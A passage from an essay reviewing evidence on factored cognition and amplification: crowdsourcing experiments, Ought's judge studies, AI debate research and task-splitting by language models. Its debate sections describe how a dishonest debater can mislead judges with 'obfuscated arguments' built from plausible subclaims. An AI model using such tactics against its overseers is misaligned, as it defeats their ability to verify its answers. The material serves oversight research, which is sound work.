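Crowdsourcing researchers have tried short shifts with far more people. Many of their studies use Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where strangers do small tasks for a few cents each. Like the people in an IDA tree, these workers come and go quickly and rarely know what the larger project is. But IDA assumes that everyone is trying to help, which may not be true of workers who are paid so little.

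In *Soylent*, Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) described a Microsoft Word add-in that sends editing jobs to these workers. When they asked people to proofread a paragraph full of mistakes, one worker inserted a single character. Another, who only had to reword a phrase, put ten synonyms for "dominant" into the middle of the sentence. As a rule of thumb, about 30% of results from open-ended tasks were poor.

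Their solution was to divide the editing into stages. To shorten a paragraph:

1. Up to ten workers mark passages that could be shorter, and the system keeps any passage that at least a fifth of them chose.
2. Up to five other workers see the passage highlighted in its paragraph and rewrite it.
3. Up to five more workers vote to remove rewrites that contain errors or change the meaning.

Separating the first two stages prevents workers from correcting only the easiest problem. The stages shortened five texts to 78–90% of their original length, with a median of about two minutes of actual work per edit. A similar process for proofreading found 33 of 49 errors and correctly fixed 29 of them, while Word's checker found 15 of the 49.

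This took a remarkable number of people. One text of 272 words needed 158 workers and cost $4.57.

Some mistakes happened because workers couldn't see one another's choices. One sentence described two parts of a computer key and gave the name of each in brackets. One worker shortened the first half by cutting the name, and another shortened the second half by cutting the description. Each cut was reasonable, but the two halves no longer matched. Both workers could read the whole paragraph, so more background would not have helped. Someone needed to compare the two edits, but in this system a program combined them. A worker in a tree who combines replies herself could catch such a mismatch if she has time to read them closely.

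Bernstein and colleagues also tested whether people can write instructions that a stranger will follow. Ten office staff and students each wrote a request for an editing task, and one of the researchers wrote five more. On average, 88% of the workers understood a request and made an honest attempt, but only 71% of the results were flawless. Some workers did only the first part of a two-part request. For example, they found a picture but not the requested proof that its licence allowed reuse.

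These error rates would make a deep tree unreliable. An answer that needs five pieces, each right 71% of the time, is right only 18% of the time. Taking the majority answer of three workers wouldn't help much, because even if they err independently, it reduces a 30% error rate only to 22%. But an IDA project would select and train its overseers, and pay them more than a few cents.

### An article written by 36 people

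Aniket Kittur and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed CrowdForge, a system for larger tasks. Some workers divide the task, others work on the pieces, and others combine the results. For an encyclopedia article about New York City, one worker listed section headings such as "History". For each section, several others supplied one fact each, and another turned the facts into a paragraph. The system then put the paragraphs in order.

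For comparison, the researchers paid eight people about the same amount to write a whole article alone. New workers rated each article out of five for its facts, language, structure and general appeal:

| Article | Average cost | Average length | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five articles, with about 36 small tasks each | $3.26 | 658 words | 4.01 |
| Eight articles by one person each | $3.05 | 393 words | 3.75 |
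| Simple English Wikipedia's article | not applicable | not given | 3.95 |

The groups also produced fewer bad articles. This supports the weak version of factored cognition, in which a team beats one of its members, but it is less convincing as evidence about difficult thinking. Someone paid three dollars for a whole article has little reason to write a long one, so the result may reflect how much effort people were willing to put in. The raters also weren't experts on New York, and a reference article is easy to divide because its sections hardly depend on each other.

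Kittur's group got a similar result when it asked workers for a table comparing cars for a family. Workers completed the table in 54 tasks for $3.70, but no single worker would produce one, even for more money. Again, it is hard to tell whether dividing the work made it possible or just made it more attractive to workers.

One of the New York articles shows how much depends on the person who writes the outline. A single worker wrote each outline, and when one was bad, everything based on it suffered. In another test, 20 people wrote outlines for an article about an oil spill. A different worker then combined three of these outlines without adding anything new, and the researchers repeated this 20 times. Other workers who compared the two kinds of outline preferred the combined ones 61% of the time. An overseer could do the same before she commits to a plan, by asking three assistants how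 they would split the task and combining the best parts of their answers.

The hardest test was turning a research paper from *Science* into a newspaper article. The paper described an artificial music market in which people's song choices depended on what others had chosen. The researchers first showed workers the paper and asked for the most important thing a general reader should know, but that was too much for one short task. It went better when workers received just the abstract, along with an abstract and opening paragraph from another article as an example.

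After several rounds of redesign with two journalists, the project used 31 kinds of subtask and 262 contributions, and cost about $100. Four judges, including a journalist and the paper's first author, gave the best opening paragraph 6.25 out of 7 and the worst 1.25. The workers did less well at describing what the researchers had done, and no description scored above 4.4. None of the opening paragraphs or descriptions mentioned the paper's finding that the popularity of songs was very unpredictable.

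The missing result is awkward for factored cognition because a vote among the workers would not have restored it. But the paper's author pointed out that many professional reporters missed it too, and the journalist thought newspaper readers might not care about it. So the workers may have made an editorial choice that experts also make. However, they couldn't redesign the task when it was too big for them. Kittur's group and the journalists, who understood the whole project, did that over several attempts.

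### Letting the workers do the splitting

In IDA, the people doing the work also have to divide it. Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann tested something close to this in 2012 with a system called Turkomatic. It let Mechanical Turk workers break a complicated task into simpler steps, which went to other workers who could break them down again. The workers' plans were only partly successful when nobody supervised them, but results improved substantially when the person who requested the work could watch and edit the plan as it developed.

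This is probably the crowdsourcing result most relevant to competent task decomposition. The same kind of worker who could write a decent paragraph from five facts had much more trouble deciding what the pieces should be. In a large tree, the overseer at the top can correct her own plan and perhaps look at a few below it, but she can't step in on thousands.

Kittur's group later built the Knowledge Accelerator, which answers open questions by collecting and organising information from the web. Its workers earned $1 for five to ten minutes of work, without a moderator. According to Neuroscience News' *Crowd Augmented Cognition*, other crowd workers judged its articles more useful than pages from the top five Google results. So short-term workers can assemble an article without anybody seeing the whole, though here too the researchers had designed the system that divided the work. The task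 was also to organise things other people already knew, whereas nobody could have found the idea of counting the elements that commute with *a* just by collecting facts.

### Experts with hours instead of minutes

A high-bandwidth overseer may have up to a day, so Mechanical Turk is a rather harsh comparison. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (2014), Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues tried longer shifts with people who already had the right skills. They hired designers, programmers and other specialists online, often three to six at a time, and divided each project into linked blocks of work.

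One project turned a rough sketch of a website into a user-tested prototype. For example, a designer might have two hours to draw the screens, and a usability specialist two hours to list problems with them. The designer would then revise the drawings, and a programmer would have six hours to build a working version. Each block had a defined input and output, much like the subtasks Goldhaber wanted. Teams of this kind also developed courses and made animated films. Retelny and colleagues found that these teams needed half the work time of teams that organised themselves.

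These sessions are within Saunders's limits, but a programmer working for six hours already had years of training. Everyone could also see the whole project's timeline and discuss problems in a chat, and one person was responsible for each block. The study shows that good handovers save time when every worker already understands her own part. It doesn't test whether a computer science graduate could replace the usability specialist by asking enough people enough questions.

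Three members of the same group later became more pessimistic. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2018), Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein followed 22 workers in six teams developing websites. A fixed plan helped the teams coordinate but often prevented them from changing course when they needed to. Since complex projects generally require people to adapt, the researchers suggested that such work may remain beyond any system that relies on a plan made in advance.

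This objection is weaker against IDA than against the systems they studied, because the overseer can change her plan as the replies come in. But the problem remains further down the tree. If a worker three levels below discovers that her question was the wrong one, she can only say so in her reply and hope that the people above her pass it on, whereas on a website team she could have told everyone in the chat.

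The Polymath Project was the furthest from short shifts, because it let experts work together for as long as they liked. In early 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. They worked on the case of a noughts-and-crosses board that is three squares wide but has many dimensions. If you mark any fixed share of the squares, however small, you will complete a line once the board has enough dimensions. After 37 days, Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded. By then, 27 people had written about 800 comments.

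This resembles factored cognition in that Gowers asked people to post small ideas early instead of going away to develop them alone, and hoped that nobody would have to think very hard. But the comments came to about 170,000 words, which takes more than eleven hours to read at 250 words a minute. A fifteen-minute worker could read about 2% of them, while the participants could follow the discussion for weeks. Some of the participants were also among the best mathematicians in the world. When one of them suggested a promising comparison with another theorem, others could recognise why it mattered.

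Polymath is good evidence that many small public contributions can advance hard mathematics. It provides little evidence about whether this would work if each contributor forgot the discussion after a day, let alone if none of them had studied mathematics.

### What training might add

Saunders warns against thinking of HCH as a version of Mechanical Turk. In the simple picture, someone hires Bob, gives him questions and lets him decide how to split them. In what Saunders considers a stronger version, a research team first experiments with many ways of splitting questions and writes a manual. Bob studies the manual, and the team monitors his work. Saunders compares this to training translators, who can learn to translate any ten-word English sentence into German even though nobody could write down translations of them all.

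His main concern is safety. He doesn't trust a tree of well-meaning Bobs to keep working properly as it grows, because they might hand control to an unsafe process without realising it. But his distinction also affects what we should learn from the experiments about competence. The relay players and the Turkomatic workers had no manual and little practice, so their failures don't show what trained people could do. CrowdForge got its best results after researchers had worked out which instructions and examples the workers needed, which is the kind of advice a good manual would contain.

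A manual has a drawback, though. Someone objected to Saunders that if researchers have to work out in advance the right way to reason, the proposal loses one of its attractions, that people could rely on ordinary human judgement. Whoever replied, probably Saunders, partly agreed but said that Bob would still contribute something. For example, he could understand a question with a typo even if the manual didn't mention typos.

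It is also unclear how general such a manual could be. The instructions for the article on the music market took several attempts, and they apply to newspaper articles about research. An advanced textbook might need different instructions for nearly every chapter. If the people writing the manual have to understand group theory to explain how to split its problems, the system still depends on their expertise.

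### One clever person with a search engine

To know whether splitting a problem helps, we also need to know how well the workers would do without splitting it. The best figures for hard science questions come from GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions so that the answers would be hard to find online. Other specialists in the same subject then tried to answer them, as did highly skilled people from different fields who could use the web freely.

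The specialists answered 65% of the questions correctly. People from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25%. If we assume everyone either knows the answer or guesses at random, the specialists knew it about 53% of the time and the others about 12%.

Half an hour is twice the shortest session Saunders allows, and the people involved had more scientific training than Ought's standard worker. So one capable outsider with a search engine barely improves on guessing, which leaves plenty of room for a tree to do better. It also means the workers couldn't simply look up what they needed.

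GPQA questions would make a good test for a tree of people. To show that splitting the questions helped, a tree of 100 people would have to beat 100 people who worked separately for the same number of hours and then voted. Those separate voters might already do much better than 34%. On an average question, 34 of them would choose the right answer, and if the other 66 votes divided evenly among the three wrong options, each would get only 22 and the right answer would win. The votes wouldn't always divide so evenly, since some wrong answers are much more tempting than others.

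## Is it easier to split up the checking of an answer than the finding of it?

Someone who can't answer a GPQA question might still be able to choose the better of two proposed answers, especially if she can question the people who proposed them. In March 2019, Ought reorganised its experiments around this possibility. Until then, its participants had split up tasks to complete them, which Ought calls factored generation. After the change, they split up the work of judging answers supplied by others, which Ought calls factored evaluation.

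Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives an example. A participant in factored generation has to list all the nouns in a sentence, while a participant in factored evaluation only has to say which of two answers, "dog" or "cat", is better.

### Why Ought changed course

The immediate problem was that splitting any interesting task into small pieces required extremely large trees. Ought could have had experts answer whole branches and an adversary pick the branches most likely to fail, but that is already close to factored evaluation.

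Ought also saw no point in rebuilding, piece by piece, answers that experts or ordinarily trained AI systems could already give. This is a good reply to the objection that a tree lacks intuition, because an expert can use intuition to find the answer and the tree only has to check it. Checking is often easier. A Sudoku, for example, may take half an hour to solve and a minute to check.

Another reason had to do with training. A model that can't copy a demonstration exactly also needs to learn which of its imperfect attempts are better. A judge who compares answers provides this information directly, as a reward.

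As a result, the overseer in IDA works out with her assistants which of the model's proposed comparisons of the two transit systems is better, instead of writing the comparison herself. This is Hubinger's approval-based amplification, so factored evaluation is useful only if a tree of judges is hard to fool.

### A judge who reads 650 characters

Ought tested this with reading tasks. A judge had to say, for example, what a reviewer on the music site Pitchfork thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, or about 110 words. Two experts had read the whole review. One answered honestly, while the other tried to get the judge to accept a plausible but false answer. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each one, and a new judge decided which reply to believe, asking further questions if necessary. The experts could lie about anything except quotations from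 the text.

In a talk, Stuhlmüller worked through a session on Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. One expert says the plan had fundamental problems, and the other says it could have worked if commanders hadn't opposed it. The judge knows nothing about the project, so both sound reasonable. Her questions bring up the television programme *MythBusters*, which built a boat from the same material. Further down the decomposition, another judge only has to decide whether the builders thought the material would work at full size. One expert quotes a passage saying the material is bulletproof. The other quotes the builders doubting that anyone could make an aircraft carrier from it, which clearly answers the question better.

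By October 2019, more than 60 people were spending a combined 150-plus hours a week on these experiments. Ought reported that it hadn't yet shown the method to work reliably. The trees were still too large. One ran for more than two months without reaching an answer, although 22 people had completed 195 assignments on its 42 subquestions. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single path through the tree, with the loser on that path conceding the rest. This saves a lot of work, but it requires the honest expert to know where the other's argument goes wrong.

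Ought had also hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win. Participants mostly found tricks that suited Pitchfork reviews. Christiano and Saunders suggested a more general strategy, in which the judge asks the experts what procedure to use to compare their answers and then follows it. Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with some knowledge of probability and logic, needed to work on strategies for long stretches. As with the crowdsourced newspaper article, the workers needed someone with more time to design the process for them.

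### Movie reviews, one step at a time

Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes a simpler experiment, in which the judges asked no questions. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that she considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One claim was that the film "takes a progressive stance on gender relations". She then wrote an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true, and a second expert added quotations that might undermine it.

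The arguments came in three sizes:

- At depth 0, judges saw only the claim.
- At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it.
- At depth 2, the claim rested on several subclaims, each with its own quotations. Some judges assessed whether the quotations supported a subclaim, and others whether the subclaims, if true, would support the main claim.

Each judge saw one step, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely the claim in that step was to be true. At least four people judged every step. The system accepted a claim only if every step of its argument passed.

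The analysis covered 49 reviews and 2,722 judgments. Ought wanted few false claims to get through, so it looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of the accepted claims true. The figures for depths 0 and 1 include two extra claims:

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
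| Correct decisions overall | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Judges who saw only the claim were guessing, and correctly judged 20 of 51 claims when they had to choose between true and false. Quotations clearly helped, so people who hadn't read a review could catch some false claims about it.

The rest of the result is weak. Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, and separately for each depth. At depth 2, the best setting rejected a step if practically the lowest of the judges' estimates was below 23%, so one sceptical judge could cause a claim to be rejected. With a more ordinary rule, which ignored the lowest quarter of the estimates and required the next one to be above 50%, just under 60% of decisions were correct and about 40% of accepted claims were false.

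Depth 2 also did barely better than depth 1. The difference was one or two claims, and some depth-2 judges could read 600 characters instead of 400. A tree is useful for IDA only if adding levels lets it judge things that a shallower tree can't, and this experiment gives no good evidence of that.

Judges disagreed widely about the same step. Because every step must pass, a true claim can be rejected when one judge fails a sound step. Depth-2 arguments had 4.2 steps on average, so if judges pass a sound step 80% of the time, they will accept only about 39% of true claims, which is close to the observed rate.

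The false claims that judges accepted usually depended on an omission. One was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it had spread, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic approach to history. Judges didn't notice the gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because he was only allowed to quote. In another review, the words "kids" and "brats" made a group of activists sound like high-school students. Other details showed that they were older, but no short quotation did.

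Some true claims also failed because the judges needed more context. A reviewer may show over two paragraphs that he likes a film without ever saying so, and then no single sentence proves it.

### Did Ought's experiments fail?

Many people now think so. *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, a question on an online forum, assumes that Ought's attempts at factored cognition failed and made many people pessimistic. The person asking isn't sure that this counts against IDA, because Ought wanted pieces that somebody could finish quickly and IDA doesn't require that. This difference matters for a high-bandwidth overseer who has a whole day and can read far more than 650 characters.

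Wei Dai drew a milder conclusion in a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020). He found the experiments not very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further ones Ought had planned.

Ought's account is closer to his. In 2018, Ought said its early experiments were "exploratory" and not meant to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. It said the same of the movie-review experiment, and expected larger trees and better instructions to improve the results. It later moved on to splitting up the reasoning of language models. *Ought will host a factored cognition "Lab Meeting"*, an invitation to other researchers, mentions early progress on judging the quality of evidence in randomised controlled trials.

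It seems fairer to call the programme inconclusive than failed, since nobody tested large trees of well-trained judges. But it fell short of what Stuhlmüller hoped for in a 2019 talk, which was relatively conclusive evidence within about a year, at least for limited sets of questions.

### An argument with a flaw nobody can find

Ought's movie-review judges checked every step of short arguments. In a long argument, people can check only some of the steps, so somebody has to know which ones to check. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found this to be a serious problem for AI debate. They used people as the debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater can often construct a flawed argument in which neither side can locate the flaw. They call these obfuscated arguments.

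Suppose the question is whether 8,051 is prime. Quick tests show that it isn't, but they don't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater says that it is prime and splits this into eight claims: it has no factor from 2 to 12, none from 13 to 23, and so on up to 89. The claims can stop there because any number that isn't prime has a factor from 2 up to its square root, which here is just under 90. The first seven claims are true, but the last is false because 8,051 is 83 × 97.

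With a number this small, the honest debater can try all 88 candidates and find 83. If the number is the product of two primes with 300 digits each, no known method finds them in a reasonable time. Both debaters still know that one of the eight claims is false, but the honest one can only guess which. If she guesses wrong, the debate continues on a true claim and she loses.

She can tell the judge that the quick test shows there must be an error. But her opponent can likewise say that her proof that the test works contains an error he can't locate. Both arguments are complicated, and every step the judge examines looks fine.

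Barnes and Christiano don't think prime numbers would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that finding an error in her proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. They worried more about ordinary subjects, because as far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string.

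In the strategy they describe, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that supports his answer, sounds like something an honest person would say, and has about an even chance of being true even if his answer is wrong. He defends that subclaim with another of the same kind, and so on. Eventually he is either defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that he can defend almost anything.

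Length isn't an easy way to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out as trees, less than half the tree already had about 30 steps, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to reach the right verdict. Honest arguments can be this long because an expert often knows something through experience, and spelling it out for a layperson takes many steps that don't resemble the expert's own thinking. Her experience may therefore not help her find a flaw in someone else's explicit argument.

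Random checks work only for some arguments. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge checks 20 of them at random. If a single wrong step makes the conclusion false, she has a 2% chance of finding it. If it takes at least 100 wrong steps to make the conclusion false, she has at least an 88% chance of finding one when the conclusion is false.

This weakens the earlier result that debate reaches PSPACE, since that result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano now think that with realistic debaters, people can trust only conclusions that those debaters have the computing power to verify. They think the problem may limit IDA too. An overseer who asks an assistant to find the flaw in a long argument can't use the reply "there is one, but I don't know where". Ought's shortcut of following a single path through the tree would fail for the same reason.

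### Making the critic give probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing what each side has to do. The critic, Bob, no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each claim is, and his opponent, Alice, has to show that his numbers are wrong:

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob says how likely the claim in question is to be true.
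2. Alice says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are, separately and in combination.
4. If Alice called his first estimate too high or too low, she wins points if his new estimates bear her out and loses points if they don't. The further they are from the first one, the more points are at stake.
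5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process until they reach a question that a human can judge directly.

In the example with the huge number, Bob can say that it is certainly not prime and that each of the eight claims is 87.5% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent because exactly one claim is false. Alice will probably pick a true claim, in which case Bob's estimate is off by 12.5 percentage points. If she splits that claim into eight in the same way, he will typically be off by less than two points in the next round. She could win more if she knew where the factor was, but she doesn't know either.

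Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can counter any strategy a dishonest Alice uses with computing power comparable to hers. How much more he needs scales with 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Alice can therefore offer only a few subclaims at a time, far fewer than the 100 assistants in Ought's thought experiment, so the debate needs more rounds.

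The proof that an honest Alice can win requires more. She has to know the right answer to every subclaim she uses. Her argument also has to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims create only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then

*P*(the conclusion changes) ≤ *ρ* × ε,

where a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the claim is that most studies did. To overturn it, critics would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies, which makes *ρ* equal to 4. A proof with ten lines that all have to be right has a *ρ* of 10, because the chance that at least one is wrong can be ten times the chance for a single line.

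Stability also affects how well the method would train a model. In a debate that splits claims five times, Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee an honest Alice an average score of at least 1/*ρ*<sup>6</sup>. That is about 0.0002 for the drug studies and 0.000001 for the ten-line proof, when a single round can score up to 1. These are minimums, but they suggest the training signal could be very weak.

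The protocol therefore works better for claims that rest on plenty of overlapping evidence than for textbook proofs. In software, Alice would have to supply enough tests that no single one mattered much. If a correct argument isn't stable, Bob can defeat it by doubting many steps a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from false ones. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

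One commenter was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for splitting tasks. That seems right for now. The theorem also takes human judgement in the last round as the truth, and the movie-review judges couldn't agree even on much easier questions.

### Judges without time to read

Many of the experiments with human judges use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. A judge who doesn't have time to read the story is much like an overseer who receives more material than she can read.

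The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 Mechanical Turk workers 90 seconds with a story, enough time to read less than a tenth of it. Some also saw short quotations that skilled writers had chosen to support a right and a wrong answer, and some saw the writers' arguments as well. The quotations made workers more accurate, but adding the arguments didn't improve their accuracy further.

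Neither writer had answered the other, and the group suspected that debate needs replies. In the follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments, chose the 16 best of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes. Judges who saw both rounds of arguments answered 72% of the questions correctly, compared with 75% for those who saw only the story and quotations. The difference was not statistically significant. Judges made fewer mistakes when they had a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure, whether or not they saw arguments.

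A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported a more positive result. Judges couldn't read the story and relied on people who had. Those who heard two opposing experts did significantly better than those who heard a single expert, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. If the two arrangements were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 25.

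These results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who already has the story and some well-chosen quotations. The later study tested whether two opposing advisers are better than one who may be lying. An overseer who can't check the material herself is in the situation the later study tested. One who can open the pointer and read for five minutes is closer to the situation Parrish and colleagues tested, and may gain more from being shown the right passage than from hearing arguments.

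*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) surveyed 16 judges of arguments made by language models. Twelve found debates easier to judge than a single adviser's case, and 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. But quotations are much more useful for settling questions about stories than for deciding whether a proof has a gap.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tried a simpler kind of help in 2022. They let non-experts chat with an unreliable language model while answering exam questions and QuALITY questions under a time limit. People using the model did better than either the people or the model alone. Researchers call this design "sandwiching" because the model's knowledge falls between that of the people it helps and that of experts who know the right answers. The experiment was a useful early demonstration, but the models of 2022 made many mistakes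 that an attentive person could spot.

### Critics of critics

A person who can't judge an answer may be able to judge someone else's critique of it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 graduates, who had up to 20 minutes per question. Some answered exam questions, others critiqued a pair of answers by comparing them, others compared a pair of those critiques, and so on up to a third level. Everyone ended by choosing an answer.

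One third-level critique involves seven people's work, so the fair comparison is with a vote among seven people who answer separately:

| | School maths | English reading |
|---|---|---|
| One person's answer | 66% | 49% |
| Vote among seven answers | 86% | 57% |
| Third-level critique | 94% | 67% |

Third-level critics took about 14 minutes per question, which fits the shortest session Saunders allows. They gained a modest eight to ten percentage points over voting, on 64 questions per subject, but this suggests that building on other people's work can be more accurate than repeating it.

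Wen and colleagues then had people check the language model Qwen2.5-72B on harder questions. People working alone answered 44% of the maths questions correctly, and the model answered 63%. People reached 69% when they compared two of the model's answers, 70% when they compared two of its critiques, and 66% when they compared two critiques of those critiques. Seeing the model's work therefore helped people a lot, but they did only slightly better than the model alone. The model is much weaker than current ones, and the researchers left out questions that it always or never got right.

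It isn't quite factored evaluation either, because a third-level critic can read the question, both answers and all four earlier critiques. Such critics need less time and skill than someone starting from scratch, but they do have context, and the lack of it was the main difficulty for the movie-review judges.

### Specialists who can only say no

Another approach is to use people who each know one small part of a subject. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such judgments in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*.

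Suppose each question has four options, and each option belongs to a different specialist. For every question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether her option is correct. If she says no, three options remain, and nobody needs to know which is right. A system that answers wrongly will pick the option she ruled out one time in three. So if it picks ruled-out options 10% of the time, it must be wrong about 30% of the time. With *K* options, and *s* as the share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out option,

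accuracy = (*K* − 1)*s* − (*K* − 2).

Here the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. Ruling out one option gives less information than knowing the answer, so for a system that is right 70% of the time, it takes about 386 questions with one option ruled out to get as precise an estimate as 100 questions with known answers. Yin and colleagues also used the estimate to choose between designs for AI agents, which makes it a kind of training signal.

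This divides the checking differently, because the specialists never have to combine their reasons. However, the estimate applies to many questions at once, so it can show an overseer which of two systems diagnoses better, but not whether to believe a particular diagnosis. The method also requires a specialist who can reliably reject each wrong option. The computer science graduates with the algebra textbook had no such specialists, and the mistakes they needed to catch were in the steps of a proof rather than in a list of options.

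## How well do machines split tasks and solve the pieces?

A tree of people is slow and expensive, which is partly why nobody has run a very large one. Language models can replace the people, and recent systems have completed tasks with a million steps this way. The results are good when length is the only difficulty. Much less evidence exists for tasks that are hard because they need a new idea, and in many of the experiments a person or a fixed program decided in advance how to split the task.

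### Splits that somebody chose in advance

Christiano and colleagues tested IDA's training loop on five puzzles, with a program doing the splitting. One puzzle gives the model a rule, *σ*, that rearranges 64 items, and asks where an item *x* ends up after, say, 13 applications. The program splits such questions in half:

*σ*<sup>2*k*</sup>(*x*) = *σ*<sup>*k*</sup>(*σ*<sup>*k*</sup>(*x*))

*σ*<sup>2*k*+1</sup>(*x*) = *σ*(*σ*<sup>*k*</sup>(*σ*<sup>*k*</sup>(*x*)))

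To apply the rule 13 times, the system uses one subquestion to find where the item is after six applications and another to find where that item goes after six more, then looks up the last step. The model first learned to apply the rule two or three times, which requires no assistants. That let it learn up to seven applications, then up to 15, and eventually up to 63.

The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. So the loop works when somebody supplies a good way to split the task. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles can't show whether people could find such splits for real tasks.

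OpenAI next tried a realistic task with human judges. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, averaging over 100,000 words. The model could read only about 1,500 words at a time, so a fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had summarised the whole book. People who hadn't read the book compared two summaries of the same material and chose the better one. Each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much if they had needed to read the whole book first.

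For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries out of seven. The best model's summaries got a six just over 5% of the time and a five over 15% of the time, but on average they were much worse than summaries by people. The model's summaries often read like lists of events.

Some of the errors came directly from splitting the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he proposed marriage. A judge who checked the summary against only that passage would have had no reason to object. Wu and colleagues also worry that summaries could miss resentment that builds up through small details in many chapters, because each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary.

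Ratings for whole books were lower than for any single step, because mistakes at every level ended up in the final summary. A model trained on the whole tree did only about as well as one trained on just the opening passages and one summary of them. This is discouraging for IDA, which relies on later rounds to add capability. However, Wu and colleagues chose the order of training ad hoc, and a better order might have worked.

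At Ought, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, had a human developer choose the split and keep revising it. The developer ran a language model on research papers for which the right answers were known, found the step that had failed, then split that step further or reworded it. One task was to say whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, what it was:

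| Method | Was there a placebo? (48 answers) | What was it? (20 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the most relevant paragraph | 71% | 25% |
| Put the paper into a single prompt | 69% | 30% |
| Final split | 98% | 65% |
| Search for words such as "placebo" | 94% | 10% |

The final split looks impressive only on the harder question, where it gave 13 correct answers out of 20, compared with 5 for the simplest method. On the easier question, the keyword search did almost as well.

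The developers modeled part of the split on their own reasoning. The steps in this part were to list the groups in the trial, describe what each received and judge whether any of the treatments looked like a placebo. These steps contributed almost nothing. Nearly all the improvement on the easier question came from asking, for each paragraph, whether there was a placebo and then combining the answers, a split that a fixed program could have made.

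Making the pieces self-contained didn't reliably help either. In a task about how well patients had kept to their treatment, adding background to each paragraph reduced accuracy from 61% to 54%, because most paragraphs were already clear enough and the additions were confusing. Worked examples increased it to 70%. Reppert and colleagues conclude that their splits mostly helped the model make better use of long papers.

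In 2022, Press and colleagues tested language models on questions that combine several facts. Even when a model had answered every subquestion correctly, it got the original question wrong about 40% of the time. Those models are now old, but the result shows that solving every subquestion doesn't guarantee a correct final answer.

### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle to show that splitting a task as finely as possible can make even a weak model very reliable. The player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2<sup>20</sup> − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Leading models of the time usually failed beyond five or six disks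 when they had to produce all the moves themselves.

Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate agent, a fresh call to the small model GPT-4.1 mini:

1. The agent receives the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the new positions, which go to the next agent.
2. Several agents answer the same step independently until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
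3. The system discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens (about 560 words) or in the wrong format, and asks again.

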